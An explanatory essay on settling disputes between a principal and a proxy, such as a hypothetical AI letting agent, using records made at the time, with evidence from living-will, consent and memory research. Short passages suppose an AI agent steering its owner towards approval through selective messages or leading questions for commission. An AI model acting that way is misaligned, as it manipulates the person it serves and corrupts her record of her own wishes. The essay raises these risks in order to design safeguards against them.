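# Using records made at the time to judge disputes between a proxy and its principal

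## The dispute, and why the principal's memory cannot settle it

A proxy is a person or AI system that makes decisions for someone else, the principal, who is absent or incapacitated. A daughter who consents to surgery for her unconscious father is a proxy, and so is a lawyer who sells a house for an owner overseas. People have recently begun giving similar work to AI agents, programs built on language models that can answer messages, weigh offers and close deals with little supervision.

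A dispute begins when the principal says that the proxy's act was not what they wanted. The proxy may have misjudged what the principal wanted, the principal may have changed their mind since, or the principal's answer may vary from one week to the next. These cases look alike from the outside, because in each the proxy did one thing and the principal claims to have wanted another. A contemporaneous record can help to tell them apart. This is a record of a preference, a reason or a prediction made at the time somebody held it, before the dispute arose.

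### The flat and the dog

In a hypothetical case, a woman goes abroad for five months and authorises an AI agent to let her flat. She tells it to find a reliable tenant, at a fair rent, who will be out by the time she gets back. She does not mention animals. The flat stands empty for two months, and in the third the agent accepts a tenant with a dog. When the owner returns and learns about the dog, she says she would never have agreed.

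Her complaint is a return statement, which is what a principal says on returning about what they want, or wanted, in the disputed matter. It contains three claims: that she does not want a dog in the flat today, that she did not want one in month three, when the agent said yes, and that she did not want one when she left. Nobody is better placed than she is to say what she wants today, but she is a witness like any other to what she wanted in the past, and she has an interest in the outcome.

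She could also have come home, looked at the rent and said that the dog was fine. That would be ratification, a principal's approval of something already done on their behalf, which the law recognizes only under certain conditions. It would probably end the quarrel, but it would not show that the agent had judged her correctly in month three, because she might have approved for reasons that only arose later, such as the tenant leaving the place spotless. Likewise, her refusal to approve does not show that the agent had judged her wrongly.

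### Six explanations

At least six explanations fit the facts so far. They differ on what the owner wanted at three moments, and so on whether the agent was right about her wishes when it acted.

| Explanation | Her wish at departure | Her wish when the agent acted | Her wish on return | Was the agent right about her when it acted? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misreading | No dogs | No dogs | No dogs | No |
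| Change before the act | Dogs acceptable | No dogs | No dogs | No, though it would have been right at departure |
| Change after the act | Dogs acceptable | Dogs acceptable | No dogs | Yes |
| Response noise | Leans towards yes | Leans towards yes | Leans towards yes, but says no that day | Yes, about her usual answer |
| Faulty instruction | No dogs, but her words allow them | No dogs | No dogs | No, though it followed her words |
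| Change caused by the proxy | Dogs acceptable | Dogs acceptable | No dogs, because of what the agent did | Yes |

In a misreading, the proxy was wrong about the principal's preference when it acted. The owner had disliked the idea of a dog all along, and the agent supposed she wouldn't mind. People who know each other far better than an agent knows its user often make this mistake. *I Wish I Knew*, a study of 667 people aged 50 and over in Switzerland, compared respondents' beliefs about their partners' end-of-life wishes with what the partners reported. Between 35% and 81% of the answers were correct, depending on the preference, yet more than 80% of respondents felt that they knew their partner's wishes rather well or very well. The confident respondents were more accurate than the rest, but less accurate than they thought.

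If the principal's preference changed while she was away, the date of the change matters. If the owner turned against dogs in month two, before the tenant applied, the agent acted on a view she no longer held. If she turned against them in month four, the agent was right, and her complaint, however sincere, rests on a preference she did not have when the tenant applied. The change may also be temporary. New University's *Study Challenges Validity of End-of-Life Treatment Decisions* (2008) reports the psychologist Peter Ditto as saying that people tend to want life-extending treatment less just after they leave a hospital, and to want it more again three or four months later. An owner who has just found scratches on her door may likewise object to dogs only for a while.

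Response noise is variation in a person's answers to the same question when the underlying preference has not changed. Suppose the owner would say yes to a well-behaved dog on seven days out of ten, and the conversation about the tenant falls on one of the other three. The agent's estimate of her was as good as it could be, but she still complained.

Some disputes arise because the instruction was incomplete. The owner wanted no dogs, thought this too obvious to write down, and gave the agent an instruction that allowed them. This is still a kind of misreading, since the agent was wrong about what she wanted, but the error came from the instruction, and a careful human letting agent might have made it too.

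The agent's own conduct may also have caused the objection. An owner who was content in month three may have turned against dogs for good because the tenant the agent chose let the dog ruin a carpet, or because the agent's monthly messages dwelt on the barking. The agent can also influence its principal towards approval. If it spent five months sending cheerful stories about pets, the principal might ratify a decision they would not otherwise have ratified, and nobody would open a dispute.

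Real cases may mix these. The owner could have mildly opposed dogs at first and opposed them much more strongly after seeing the carpet.

Whether the agent was accurate does not settle who is at fault. Accuracy is how closely the agent's estimate matched what she wanted when it acted. Blame depends on what information the agent had, whether it could have asked her, and whether it stayed within its authority. An agent can be wrong without being at fault, as when she changes her mind in month two and tells nobody. It can also be at fault when it is right, for example if she had told it to check with her before accepting anyone, and it skipped the check but happened to guess her view correctly. She could then fairly complain that it skipped the check, but not that it misread her. Someone deciding who should pay for the carpet needs to know about blame, while someone deciding whether to let the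 agent choose the next tenant needs to know about accuracy as well.

### What people remember of their own wishes

The obvious way to choose among the six explanations is to ask the owner what she had wanted before she left. The closest evidence on how well that works comes from living wills, documents in which people state which medical treatments they would want if they could no longer decide.

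In *False memories for end-of-life decisions* (2008), Sharman, Garry, Jacobson, Loftus and Ditto asked 401 people older than 65 whether they would want treatments such as CPR and tube feeding if they were seriously ill and needed them to stay alive (Blank, *Study questions accuracy of our memory, living wills*). A year later they interviewed the participants again and tested their memory of the earlier decisions. About a third had changed their wishes. In 75% of these cases, the participants falsely remembered that their original views had matched the new ones (Scoop, *False memories and end-of-life treatment decisions*).

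The researchers also interviewed the people who would have authority to decide for the participants if the participants no longer could. These potential surrogates noticed even less, with false memories in 86% of cases. So if the owner asks her brother to confirm that she has always been against dogs in the house, his answer may add very little, because his memory of her views may have changed along with them.

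People whose views have held steady will say "I would never have agreed", but so will about 75% of those whose views have changed. The study's numbers imply that roughly 270 people held steady and 100 changed without knowing it. If everyone in the steady group remembered correctly, more than a quarter of those who believed they had been consistent were mistaken. People who don't notice that their views have changed are also less likely to correct their instructions. Garry observed that living-will forms typically remind people of their right to update them, which assumes that people recognise when their wishes have changed. An owner who promises to write to her agent if she changes her mind relies on the same assumption.

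The one-third figure may reflect changed preferences or response noise, and two interviews a year apart cannot show which. The rate also depends on the question. *Change of Health and Change of Preferences on Life-Sustaining Treatment* (Lou, Bern-Klug and Liu, 2021) used survey data on 5,646 older adults who had reported on two occasions whether their living wills asked for limits on treatment. Only 700 of them, about 12%, changed their preference at some time in eight years. But the finding about memory does not depend on why answers changed. Most of the participants in the 2008 study whose answers differed were wrong about what they had said before. The owner may do better than they did, because the gap is five months rather than twelve and most people have firmer ideas about dogs than about feeding tubes.

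Someone who tries to recall what she thought last year often has no distinct memory of it, only her present view and a reasonable belief that she is much the same person as before. Sharman (2010), in *Current negative mood encourages changes in end-of-life treatment decisions*, tested how much a passing mood could affect such recall. She put participants into a positive or a negative mood and had them accept or refuse treatments in hypothetical scenarios, such as tube feeding during a coma. Four weeks later she put them into the same mood or the opposite one, had them decide again, and asked what they had chosen the first time. Those in a negative mood at the second session changed more of their decisions than those in a positive mood, and falsely remembered more of their earlier ones. Sharman interprets this to mean that current mood influences whether people change a decision, and that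 the current decision then biases their memory of the old one.

This is a problem for return statements in particular, because a principal tends to make one right after an unwelcome discovery. A mood induced in a laboratory is not the same as anger about a carpet, and we cannot tell from the experiment how large the effect would be in the flat. Still, the result is a reason to ask the owner again in a fortnight.

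People are also poor at remembering what others told them, which matters if the owner adds that the agent never raised the subject of pets with her. In a 1976 study, two clinicians, Robinson and Merav, tape-recorded their consent interviews with 20 heart patients a day or two before surgery and interviewed them again four to six months later, about as long as the owner was away. *Toward an Informed Discussion of Informed Consent* (Meisel and Roth, 1983) reports that the patients remembered only 42% of the items, even with suggestions and a point-by-point review of everything in the first interview, and that all 20 failed to recall major parts of the interview.

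Meisel and Roth reviewed such studies to criticise them, and their objections are good. The recall studies had no control groups, so the patients may have forgotten no more than anybody would. Robinson and Merav were studying their own patients. Most importantly, a patient who cannot repeat an explanation in month five may have understood it perfectly on the day, and Robinson and Merav believed that theirs had. These objections are strong reasons not to use the studies to show that informed consent is impossible. They do much less to weaken the simpler claim that people forget, and ordinary forgetting is enough to make the owner's memory unreliable. Meisel and Roth accept that doctors are well advised to document what they tell patients.

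Another study in the same review is even closer to the case of the flat because it concerned an authorisation. Forty patients had signed a form that asked for permission to use information from their medical records in teaching and research. About five to seven days later, 38 of them remembered signing a form, but half of the patients wrongly recalled consenting to research drugs, and 60% to research tests. Patients can also feel well informed without remembering the details. Duke Health's *Half of Heart Patients Unable to Recall Details of Informed Consent* reports that six weeks after a heart procedure, half of the patients could not recall specific risks or benefits, though over 90% were satisfied with their knowledge.

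Robinson and Merav could measure forgetting only because they had the tapes. Meisel and Roth complain that Cassileth and colleagues, who tested 200 cancer patients in a 1980 study, had no comparable record and presumed that doctors had explained the treatment because the consent form included a standard sentence to that effect. When one of the patients could not name a single major risk, nobody could tell whether she had forgotten the risks or had never heard them. The owner and her agent have the same problem if neither of them kept a record in month one. Researchers who study changes of mind seem to have recognized this problem, since they mostly avoid asking people to remember. *Exploring older people’s end-of-life care preferences over time* reviewed 39 studies, of which 31 followed preferences over time and only four were retrospective.

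### The quarrel over false memories

Loftus, one of the five researchers behind the 2008 study, is best known for experiments on planting memories of events that never happened. Critics think lawyers and psychologists have given these experiments too much weight. In 1995 she and Jacqueline Pickrell misled 24 participants into believing that a parent or older sibling remembered them getting lost in a shopping mall at about age five. They concluded that a quarter of the participants came to remember it, fully or partially. Gillian Murphy and colleagues repeated the study in 2023 with 123 people and reported false memories in 35% of them.

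Andrews and Brewin (2025), in *People Likely Aren’t as Susceptible to False Memories as Researchers Thought*, reexamined Murphy's transcripts. They broke the story into six core elements, such as crying and being found by an older woman, and no participant remembered all six. Half of the people Murphy's team had counted as having a false memory had really been lost before, or had been through something similar, and distinguished that event from the fake one. When asked, only 14% of participants said they had any memory of the fake event. Andrews and Brewin found five defensible cases of false memory, compared with 43 in the original count. They object in particular to using this research in court to cast doubt on plaintiffs. Loftus et al. (2025) still hold that the effect of misinformation on memory has important practical applications.

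Andrews and Brewin dispute the claim that it is easy to make someone remember an entire event that never took place. Even if they are entirely right, their criticism does not apply to the living-will study. Its participants really had answered the questions a year earlier, nobody fed them a false story, and they only had to say which way they had answered. The researchers also did not have to decide whether a rambling account counted as a partial memory, because they had the first answer on file and could compare it with the second.

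Andrews and Brewin's distinction between believing that something happened and remembering it does apply here. Some of the older people in the 2008 study may have inferred their past answer from their present view without recalling anything. This makes little difference to a dispute. If the owner is inferring what she wanted in month one from what she wants now, her statement is evidence of what she wants now, even if she calls it a memory.

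They also warn against dismissing a person's testimony merely because it could be imperfect, which is fair to the owner. Her word is still evidence of her earlier wish, though weak. It becomes stronger when something other than her memory supports it, such as an old lease of hers that barred pets, or a sister with an allergy who stays every summer.

### Statements, reasons and predictions

Such evidence turns up by luck, but a principal and a proxy who expect to disagree one day can make records on purpose. Three kinds are useful because each can be used to answer a different question.

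A preference statement records what the principal wanted on a given date. If the owner had written before leaving that she would rather not have pets but could live with a small dog, her claim that she would never have agreed would look like a change of mind or an effect of mood. A note reading "no animals" would instead suggest that the agent misread her wishes, and we would also need to know whether the agent ever saw it.

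If the owner noted that she wanted no dogs because of her sister's allergy, anyone can check later whether the sister still has the allergy and still visits, and so whether the owner had grounds to change her mind. The reason can also apply to cases her statement did not cover, such as a cat. The agent's own reasons, recorded when it accepted the tenant, are more relevant to blame because they indicate what information it was working from.

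A registered prediction is a dated, unalterable forecast of what the principal would choose, made by the proxy before it knows the answer. It prevents the agent, or the company that runs it, from claiming afterwards to have had good grounds for expecting a yes. Before she leaves, the owner can seal a held-back answer that the agent cannot see, so that the forecast can be scored against it. If the agent forecast that she would accept a dog and her sealed answer was no, it had misread her as she was at departure. If the two agree and she still objects on her return, a change in her preferences or response noise becomes the more likely explanation. Dating a change would require another answer from her, given around month three.

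## Recording preferences before the principal leaves

A patient's record can be wrong even when the patient knows what they want and has told somebody. Heyland, Barwich and colleagues (2013), in *Failure to Engage Hospitalized Elderly Patients and Their Families*, interviewed 278 patients in twelve Canadian hospitals. The patients were 80 years old on average and at high risk of dying within six months. A research assistant asked what kind of care they would want if their health got worse, and immediately afterwards a study nurse looked up the doctors' orders. Of the 199 patients who had both a stated preference and a written order, 30.2% had an order that matched their preference. Fifty-six of these patients wanted only comfort measures, but just nine of the records gave that as the goal.

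*End-of-life decision-making in very old critically ill patients* (Sviri, Nagata and colleagues, 2026) repeats the 30.2% figure without its denominator, which leaves out another 77 patients who had a preference but no written order. If we include them, about 22% of the patients with a preference had an order that matched it. The 30.2% figure also does not measure how many patients got treatment they did not want, because the researchers did not follow their later care.

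A change of mind can hardly explain the mismatch, since the nurse checked the record right after the interview. Some of it may be random error in the patients' answers. Heyland and colleagues attribute part of it to hospitals generally assuming that a patient wants resuscitation until somebody discusses it, and often nobody had discussed it. Only a quarter of the patients reported that anyone had asked them on admission about earlier discussions or documents.

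The flat owner's record could be just as bad if her agent fills in a standard form and she never looks at it. To avoid this, the agent should ask her in neutral words about the decisions likely to come up, write down her answers and their limits, and read them back to her. It should ask some of the questions again a week or two later.

### Choosing what to ask

Few owners will answer two hundred questions about a flat, so the agent has to choose which to ask. A question is worth asking if the decision will probably arise, a mistake would be serious or hard to undo, and the agent can't already guess the answer with confidence. An ordinary tenancy application is a good place to start, because it lists most of what applicants differ on, such as pets, smoking, sharers and moving dates. The agent can add problems that come with an absent owner, such as a boiler that fails while she is asleep in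 another time zone.

Questions about trade-offs tend to be more useful than questions about wishes. Most landlords would prefer a tenant without a dog, all else equal, so an agent learns little from hearing an owner say so. In month three the agent had to choose between a tenant with a dog and a flat that might stay empty for another month, and it should have asked the owner about that choice before she left.

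She also needs enough information to answer. If a third of recent enquiries for similar flats came from people with pets, a ban would rule out many potential tenants, and knowing this may change how she feels about it.

### How the wording can change the answer

The Canadian questionnaire shows how hard it is to word options neutrally. The option for patients who wanted everything done began "Aggressive use of heroic measures" and ended "to keep me alive at all costs". Only 11.9% chose it. In the Swiss survey behind *I Wish I Knew*, 63.3% said yes when asked whether they would wish to be resuscitated if their heart or breathing stopped in their current state of health. The Swiss respondents were younger and much healthier, so most of this gap may reflect a real difference in preferences. But a patient who would like doctors to try CPR might well hesitate to choose an option that mentions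 "heroic measures" and "at all costs".

The agent could ask a leading question that favors either answer. "You wouldn't mind a small dog, would you?" makes it awkward to refuse, and "Do you want a stranger's dog on your carpet?" makes it awkward to agree. A better question is "If an applicant keeps an animal, what should I do?", followed by a short list of answers that includes "ask me each time" and "not sure".

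If the form arrives with "pets allowed" already ticked and the owner doesn't change it, nobody can tell later whether she agreed with the default or overlooked it. The agent should send the form with every box empty and record an unanswered question as unanswered, not as "no objection".

The order of the questions may matter too. An owner who has just discussed damage to the carpet will think of dogs as a cause of damage, while one who has just worked out the cost of an empty month will think of them as a minor nuisance. The agent has to ask the questions in some order, but it can write down which order it used and reverse it the next time.

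An agent may also have an interest in the answer. If the company that runs it earns a commission on each letting, a permissive instruction can make the company more money, and the owner could reasonably ask afterwards whether the agent steered her. A note reading "owner is relaxed about pets" wouldn't help settle that. The log should contain the exact question, the answers offered and their order, anything already ticked, the questions that came just before, and whatever the agent explained or asked in follow-up. With an AI agent, it is easiest to save the whole exchange, along with the model version and the instructions it was running under.

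A full log lets somebody test the agent's wording years later by asking one group of landlords the agent's question and another group a plainer version. If 80% of landlords accept a dog under the agent's wording and 50% under the plain one, the owner's "yes" was weaker evidence than it seemed. The test would show roughly how much the wording affected landlords' answers, but not how the owner would have answered the plain question.

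### What to write down

A bare "yes" or "no" leaves out how much the principal cares, and even people who know her well are likely to misjudge that. In the Swiss study, respondents rated how important their partner would find each of eleven end-of-life wishes, on a four-point scale. On average, they correctly judged whether a wish was important or unimportant for 8.6 of the eleven, but got the exact rating right for only 5.1. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* (Clayton, Supiano and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2009 study of 267 people with cognitive impairment, each paired with their surrogate. The surrogates generally knew which values mattered to the person but underestimated how much 16 of the 24 values mattered.

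Scoring a preference out of ten is a start, but one person's six may mean the same as another's nine. It also helps to ask what the principal would give up to have the preference met. For example, if an owner says they would rather lose a month's rent than have a dog in the flat, an agent can use that statement and a third party can understand it.

The entry should also record how much freedom the proxy has to depart from the stated preference, because two principals can write identical instructions but differ on how strictly they want them followed. *Can surrogates really know patients' wishes?* describes a Johns Hopkins study in which many patients wanted their surrogates to keep closely to definite instructions, while others wanted their family to do whatever seemed best at the time. Maryland was then revising its advance directives, the forms in which people set out their wishes for future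 care, so that people could say whether they wanted their instructions read literally.

Every entry needs an expiry date and a way to revoke it. The owner should know where to send a revocation, when it takes effect, and what happens if the agent has already signed a lease. She may not notice that her views have changed, so it is safer for the entry to lapse, or for the agent to ask again, on a fixed date and after events that might change her mind. *Stability over time in the preferences of older persons for life-sustaining treatment* gives some idea of what those events might be. This 2013 study surveyed 85 older people in Granada about their treatment preferences twice, 18 months apart. Illness and the death of a relative affected whether their answers changed, but age, hospital stays and how healthy they felt did not. 86% of them did not change their answers, so the finding rests on the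 dozen or so who did.

Here is how the entry on pets might look if the owner and her agent had made one before she left on 1 April.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Decision | Whether to accept a tenant who keeps an animal |
| Date and setting | 14 March, 10:20, by text chat; owner at home, not in a hurry |
| Asked by | The letting agent (AI); full exchange saved |
| Told beforehand | About a third of recent enquiries for similar flats came from people with pets |
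| Exact question | "If an applicant keeps an animal, what should I do?" |
| Options, in order | Refuse; accept; depends on the animal; ask me each time; not sure. None ticked in advance |
| Previous question | Lowest acceptable rent |
| Answer | "Depends on the animal. I'd rather not, but I could live with a small dog." |
| Strength | 4 out of 10 against. Would take a small dog sooner than leave the flat empty for another month |
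| Conditions | One dog; a previous landlord confirms that it did no damage |
| Scope | This flat and this letting. Cats and other animals not discussed |
| Leeway | Agent may judge the dog's temperament, but must ask before accepting a larger dog or a second one |
| Expiry | 1 September, when she returns. Agent asks again on 1 June, or sooner if anyone else is going to live in the flat |
| Revocation | Any written message to the agent, effective when the agent acknowledges it. Does not undo a signed lease |
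| Read-back | Agent wrote "small dog (under 20 kg)". Owner corrected this to "under 10 kg" |
| Second asking | 25 March, options reversed: same answer, strength 5 |

If the tenant's dog weighs eight kilos and did no damage in its last home, the owner will find it hard to claim that she would never have agreed. If the dog weighs thirty kilos, the agent broke a condition, and we can establish that without a theory of memory. A cat would be an open case, as the entry shows.

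The correction from 20 kilos to 10 shows why entries should be read back. Both parties had agreed on "small" but meant dogs of different sizes. Clayton and colleagues analysed seven recorded planning conversations in which people with dementia and their care partners reached a shared understanding, and found that the pairs talked through concrete scenarios, clarified what they meant and confirmed what they had understood. The study included no unsuccessful conversations for comparison, so we can't tell how much these habits contributed. But the read-back in the table takes only about a minute, and it would have prevented a dispute over whether a spaniel counted as small.

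### Asking again

Asking a second time is meant to measure response noise. Studies of patients give some idea of how much noise to expect, though their interpretations of the findings differ.

*Stability of End-of-Life Preferences* (Auriemma, Nadiger and colleagues, 2014) reviewed 59 studies that had asked patients about their preferences more than once. Twenty-four gave enough data to work out how many preferences, or how many patients, had stayed the same. In 17 of the 24 (71%), more than 70% of preferences were stable. The 71% is a share of studies. The review gave no average for the share of preferences that were stable, because the studies differed too much in their questions, their intervals and what they counted as stable.

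Preferences to refuse treatment were generally steadier than preferences to receive it. If the same is true of landlords, which is only a guess, a permission such as "small dogs are fine" needs an earlier review date than a ban.

In *Instability in End-of-Life Goals and Preferences of Patients Who Are Seriously Ill*, Murali, Poco and Malhotra (2025) reviewed 25 newer studies with 5,711 patients and found less stability than earlier reviews had. In ten of these studies, at least half of the patients changed their goals or preferences. Murali and colleagues argue that earlier reviews found stability because they relied on studies that asked patients only twice, a short time apart. Among the 15 studies that Murali and colleagues rated as good, the share of patients who changed was about seven percentage points higher for each additional time patients were asked.

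But they counted a patient as unstable after a single change, so the more often researchers ask, the more patients will seem unstable through noise alone. The owner in the earlier example would accept a well-behaved dog on seven days out of ten. If the agent asks her twice and her answers are independent, the chance that they differ is 1 − (0.7² + 0.3²), or 42%. The chance of at least one difference rises to 63% if it asks three times and 83% if it asks five times, even though her underlying preference hasn't changed.

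The same 15 studies offer weak evidence that some of the change is noise. If preferences were mainly drifting, longer studies should have found more change, but Murali and colleagues found no association between change and length of follow-up, though 15 dissimilar studies are too few to rule one out. Noise probably doesn't explain all of the change, because some studies linked changes to illness, hopelessness or a poor understanding of the prognosis. I.M. Matters (2012) reports a two-year study in which nearly half of the patients were inconsistent in their wishes about treatment. Patients whose health got worse changed their wishes more often, but some whose health was stable changed theirs too.

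These studies mostly waited months before asking again, which left time for real changes. The agent should wait a week or two, long enough for the owner to forget some of her exact answers and short enough that little is likely to have happened to her. It should repeat perhaps ten of the original questions, with the options in a different order and without showing her the earlier answers.

Suppose two of her ten yes-or-no answers differ between the two askings. If each answer independently has probability e of departing from her usual one, the two askings will disagree on a question with probability 2e(1 − e). Setting this equal to 0.2 gives e ≈ 0.11, so roughly one answer in nine is not her usual one. This is only a rough estimate, because two disagreements in ten are compatible with a true disagreement rate of about 3% to 56%. It is still better than assuming her answers never vary, or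 deciding after a dispute that they always do.

The average also hides differences between questions. She may be firm about smoking and undecided about dogs. When her two answers to a question differ, the agent should keep both. It can then ask her whether thinking about the question changed her mind. If it did, the difference was not noise, and the agent should follow her second answer.

### Specific instructions and general values

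Specific instructions fail in cases that nobody foresaw. An instruction about dogs does not cover a parrot, or a tenant who has no pets but fosters greyhounds at weekends, and a longer list of instructions will still miss some cases. Instructions can also fail in cases the owner did foresee, if circumstances change. She may ban dogs when the rental market is busy but no longer want the ban once the flat has been empty for four months.

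General statements of values often fail to settle specific cases, even though they apply to all of them. An agent told to "treat the flat as if it were your own" could accept the dog, because many people keep dogs at home, or refuse it, because careful owners protect their floors. Since the agent could cite the instruction in defence of either decision, it doesn't help anyone judge which one the owner wanted.

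*The stability of care preferences following acute illness* shows how little general values can distinguish one person from another. Frail older people rated the importance of six goals over 24 weeks. At the start, between 77% and 89% rated five of them as important: quality of life, independence, comfort, supporting those close to them, and staying out of hospital. A doctor who reads that a patient values both comfort and staying out of hospital learns what most other patients would also say, and still doesn't know what to do if the patient can be made comfortable only in a hospital.

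People were much more evenly divided on the sixth goal, extending life, which 43% rated as important at the start. It was also the least stable goal. Only 61% of participants rated it consistently throughout, against at least 80% for each of the others. So the goals that seemed most dependable were those nearly everybody shared. Murali and colleagues also found that broad goals were no more stable than preferences about particular treatments. There is less evidence on goals, though, as only four of the 39 studies in *Exploring older people’s end-of-life care preferences over time* looked at them.

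Ditto and colleagues (2001), in *Advance directives as acts of communication*, tested whether either kind of statement helps a proxy. Their randomised trial included 401 outpatients aged 65 or older and the people they had chosen to decide for them, mostly spouses and children. Each proxy predicted whether the patient would want each of four life-sustaining treatments in nine illness scenarios. One group made the predictions without a directive. The other four groups first read a directive the patient had completed, based on either specific scenarios or general values. In two of these groups, the proxy and patient also discussed the directive.

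None of the four versions significantly improved accuracy for any treatment or scenario. But when the patient had not completed a directive before the study, discussion made surrogates feel that they understood the patient better. An agent and an owner may likewise feel more confident after a good conversation without being better informed.

Other studies are more encouraging. Clayton and colleagues list a 1998 study of 300 pairs in which the odds of a correct prediction were 1.89 times as high when the patient had discussed end-of-life care in detail with the surrogate. But families who have such discussions may already understand each other better than most, a difference that random assignment removes. Two large studies of 2,750 couples or other pairs, from 2008 and 2009, found no gain in accuracy from planning. The trial deserves the most weight, at least on whether directives improve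 predictions.

Directives can still help settle a dispute. Ditto and colleagues measured whether reading a directive helped a surrogate predict the patient's answers to a set of questions. When the owner comes home and complains about the dog, the question is what she said about dogs in March, and a saved answer shows that whether or not it helped the agent predict her preferences. The trial does give reason for caution about preferences she never stated. If the agent claims to have inferred her view of parrots from her view of small dogs, nobody should trust that inference merely because the agent had read her entry on dogs.

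It is probably best to write specific answers for the likely decisions and rank a few values for the rest. Ranking makes a general statement rule something out. "A quiet building matters more to me than £100 a month" rules out a noisy tenant who offers £80 extra, but "I value quiet" does not. Before accepting a general statement, the owner and the agent should try to name an act that would violate it. If they can't, the statement needs rewriting.

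### What a signature proves

The owner could sign all of this, and hospitals have long relied on signatures. A signed consent form is good evidence that a patient signed a particular text on a particular day. It is much weaker evidence that she read the text, and it does not establish that she understood it or knew the alternatives.

The UK Supreme Court made a similar point in *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015). Nadine Montgomery, a small woman with diabetes, gave birth to a son in 1999. Women with diabetes have a 9–10% risk that the baby's shoulders will get stuck during a vaginal delivery. Her obstetrician thought the risk of serious harm to the baby was very small and that women who heard about the problem would ask for a caesarean, so she did not mention it. The baby's shoulders got stuck, and he was left with severe disabilities.

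British courts had previously judged such silences largely by medical custom. Under the 1985 House of Lords decision in *Sidaway*, a doctor was generally not negligent if a responsible body of doctors would have disclosed no more. *Montgomery* replaced this with a duty to take reasonable care that the patient knows of any material risks in the recommended treatment and of any reasonable alternatives. A risk is material if a reasonable person in the patient's position would probably consider it significant, or if the doctor knows or should know that this particular patient would. There are narrow exceptions, such as when disclosure would seriously damage the patient's health. The court also said that a doctor does not meet the duty by overwhelming a patient with technical detail or routinely demanding a signature.

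The judges also had to decide what Montgomery would have chosen if she had known of the risk. Nobody had asked her at the time, so there was no record of her preference. The trial judge thought she would have gone ahead with a vaginal delivery. The Supreme Court concluded that she would probably have chosen a caesarean, and gave weight to the obstetrician's evidence that Montgomery would have asked for one.

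Although *Montgomery* governs doctors and letting agents have different duties, its reasoning helps in judging how much weight to give an instruction. An owner who signs "any reliable tenant" without being told that many applicants have dogs has authorised the agent to find a tenant, but she has not expressed a view about dogs. The entry for the flat therefore includes a line for what she knew before she signed.

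Notes of the conversation are more useful than a signature alone because they can show which subjects came up and what the principal asked. But one party chooses what to include in them, and a recording leaves less room for that. California Healthline's *ADVANCE DIRECTIVES* reports a study in which James Tulsky's team taped 56 conversations about directives between doctors and elderly or seriously ill patients. The conversations averaged five minutes, and the doctors did two-thirds of the talking and used vague language about how ill the patient might become. A note reading "advance directive discussed" would have been accurate for all 56 conversations but left out these details. Relias Media's *How Do Physicians Communicate About Advance Directives?* concludes that doctors cannot tell from an existing directive whether the discussion behind it was good enough to bring out the patient's preferences,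 and recommends confirming them again before acting.

Even a perfect recording shows only what people said, not what they understood. According to The ASCO Post, research shows that patients leave planning sessions with serious misconceptions about life-sustaining treatment, though they presumably seemed to agree at the time. The agent can check for misunderstandings by asking the owner to predict what it will do: "Suppose someone applies next month with a Labrador. What do you think I'll tell them?" If she answers that it will turn them down, but the agent had planned to write to her for permission, they have found the misunderstanding while she is still at home to correct it.

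## Recording reasons, and how far to trust them

According to the entry on pets, the owner would take a small dog sooner than leave the flat empty for another month. If the agent had also asked why, and she had answered, "I need the rent for the mortgage," her answer would have helped the agent with applicants nobody thought of in March. A tenant with a cat can pay the rent too, so the same reason applies to the cat. It would not justify choosing the dog if somebody without animals offered the same rent for the same dates. And if an applicant wants the first two months free, the agent can see that agreeing would leave the owner without the rent she needs for those months, although the entry doesn't mention free months.

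People rarely have only one reason for a decision, so any single reason is a limited guide to other cases. The owner would accept a dog because of her mortgage, but she presumably hesitates because of her carpet. Knowing about the mortgage doesn't help the agent judge how much damage a cat would do. The agent should therefore ask why she would accept a dog and why she would rather not.

A recorded reason is also useful after a dispute, because it separates what the owner believed about her situation from what she cared about, and either can change without the other.

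### Three patterns in the flat

Suppose the tenant's dog weighed eight kilos and met every condition in the entry, but the owner came home and said she would never have agreed.

If she has since paid off the mortgage, her circumstances have changed, but her priorities may be the same. For the next letting, the agent may only need to update its facts about her. A letter from the lender will date the payoff more reliably than her memory can, and will show whether the reason still held when the agent accepted the tenant. But her preference may not have ended with the mortgage, since she might still have wanted the rent for something else.

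In another version, her mortgage payments are as large as ever, but she now says she would rather lose a month's rent than risk the carpet. Here her values have changed, and a lender's letter can't show when. The change is also harder to distinguish from response noise or a bad mood, since the only evidence is what she says now. One check is to ask her about other choices that depend on the same ranking, such as whether she would turn down a reliable tenant with toddlers. If she puts the flat's condition first each time, and does so again a fortnight later, a change of values becomes more plausible. The mortgage may also never have been her main reason, and that is surprisingly hard to rule out.

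Or the fault may lie in the agent's own log, where the entry for month three is "Owner likes dogs, so accept." She never said that, and nothing like it appears in the saved exchange. This is evidence of misreading even though the dog met her conditions, because the agent relied on a false belief about her. The same belief might lead it to accept the next applicant's dog at a lower rent. An agent can still fairly infer a reason the owner never stated, perhaps from a photograph of her with a spaniel, so the log should mark which reasons she gave and which the agent inferred, and from what.

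All three patterns assume that the recorded reason was the real one. That assumption needs testing for the owner and for the agent.

### How well people know their own reasons

*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes the best-known evidence against trusting the reasons people give, a set of small experiments. In one, 52 passers-by in a shop judged which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. They chose the right-most pair almost four times as often as the left-most, but nobody mentioned position when explaining their choice, and nearly everyone denied its influence when asked directly.

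In another experiment, 81 students memorised word pairs such as "ocean-moon" and later named a detergent and other things. On average, the pairs doubled the frequency of the target answers, such as "Tide", from 10% to 20%. Students almost never gave the word pairs as a reason. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, or that their mothers used it. When the researchers asked about the pairs, about a third of the students agreed that the pairs had probably affected their answers, but for some words far more students reported an effect than could have been affected.

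Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain their choices by drawing on general ideas about what would plausibly cause them. Such explanations are right when the real cause is noticeable and plausible, and wrong otherwise. On this theory, the owner's mortgage is a fairly safe reason because it is an obvious cause of wanting rent, though a stranger could have guessed it for the same reason. The owner would be least reliable about influences like the order of the options on the agent's form, so the log records that order separately.

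The researchers admit that they picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong. They add that they picked badly, since most of the influences they expected to matter had no effect. A philosophical reply, *Telling Just What We Know* (2025), argues that the stocking experiment tests whether people know the psychological causes of a decision, not whether they can observe themselves deciding. That may defend introspection, but it helps less in a dispute, where we want to know what caused the owner's preference.

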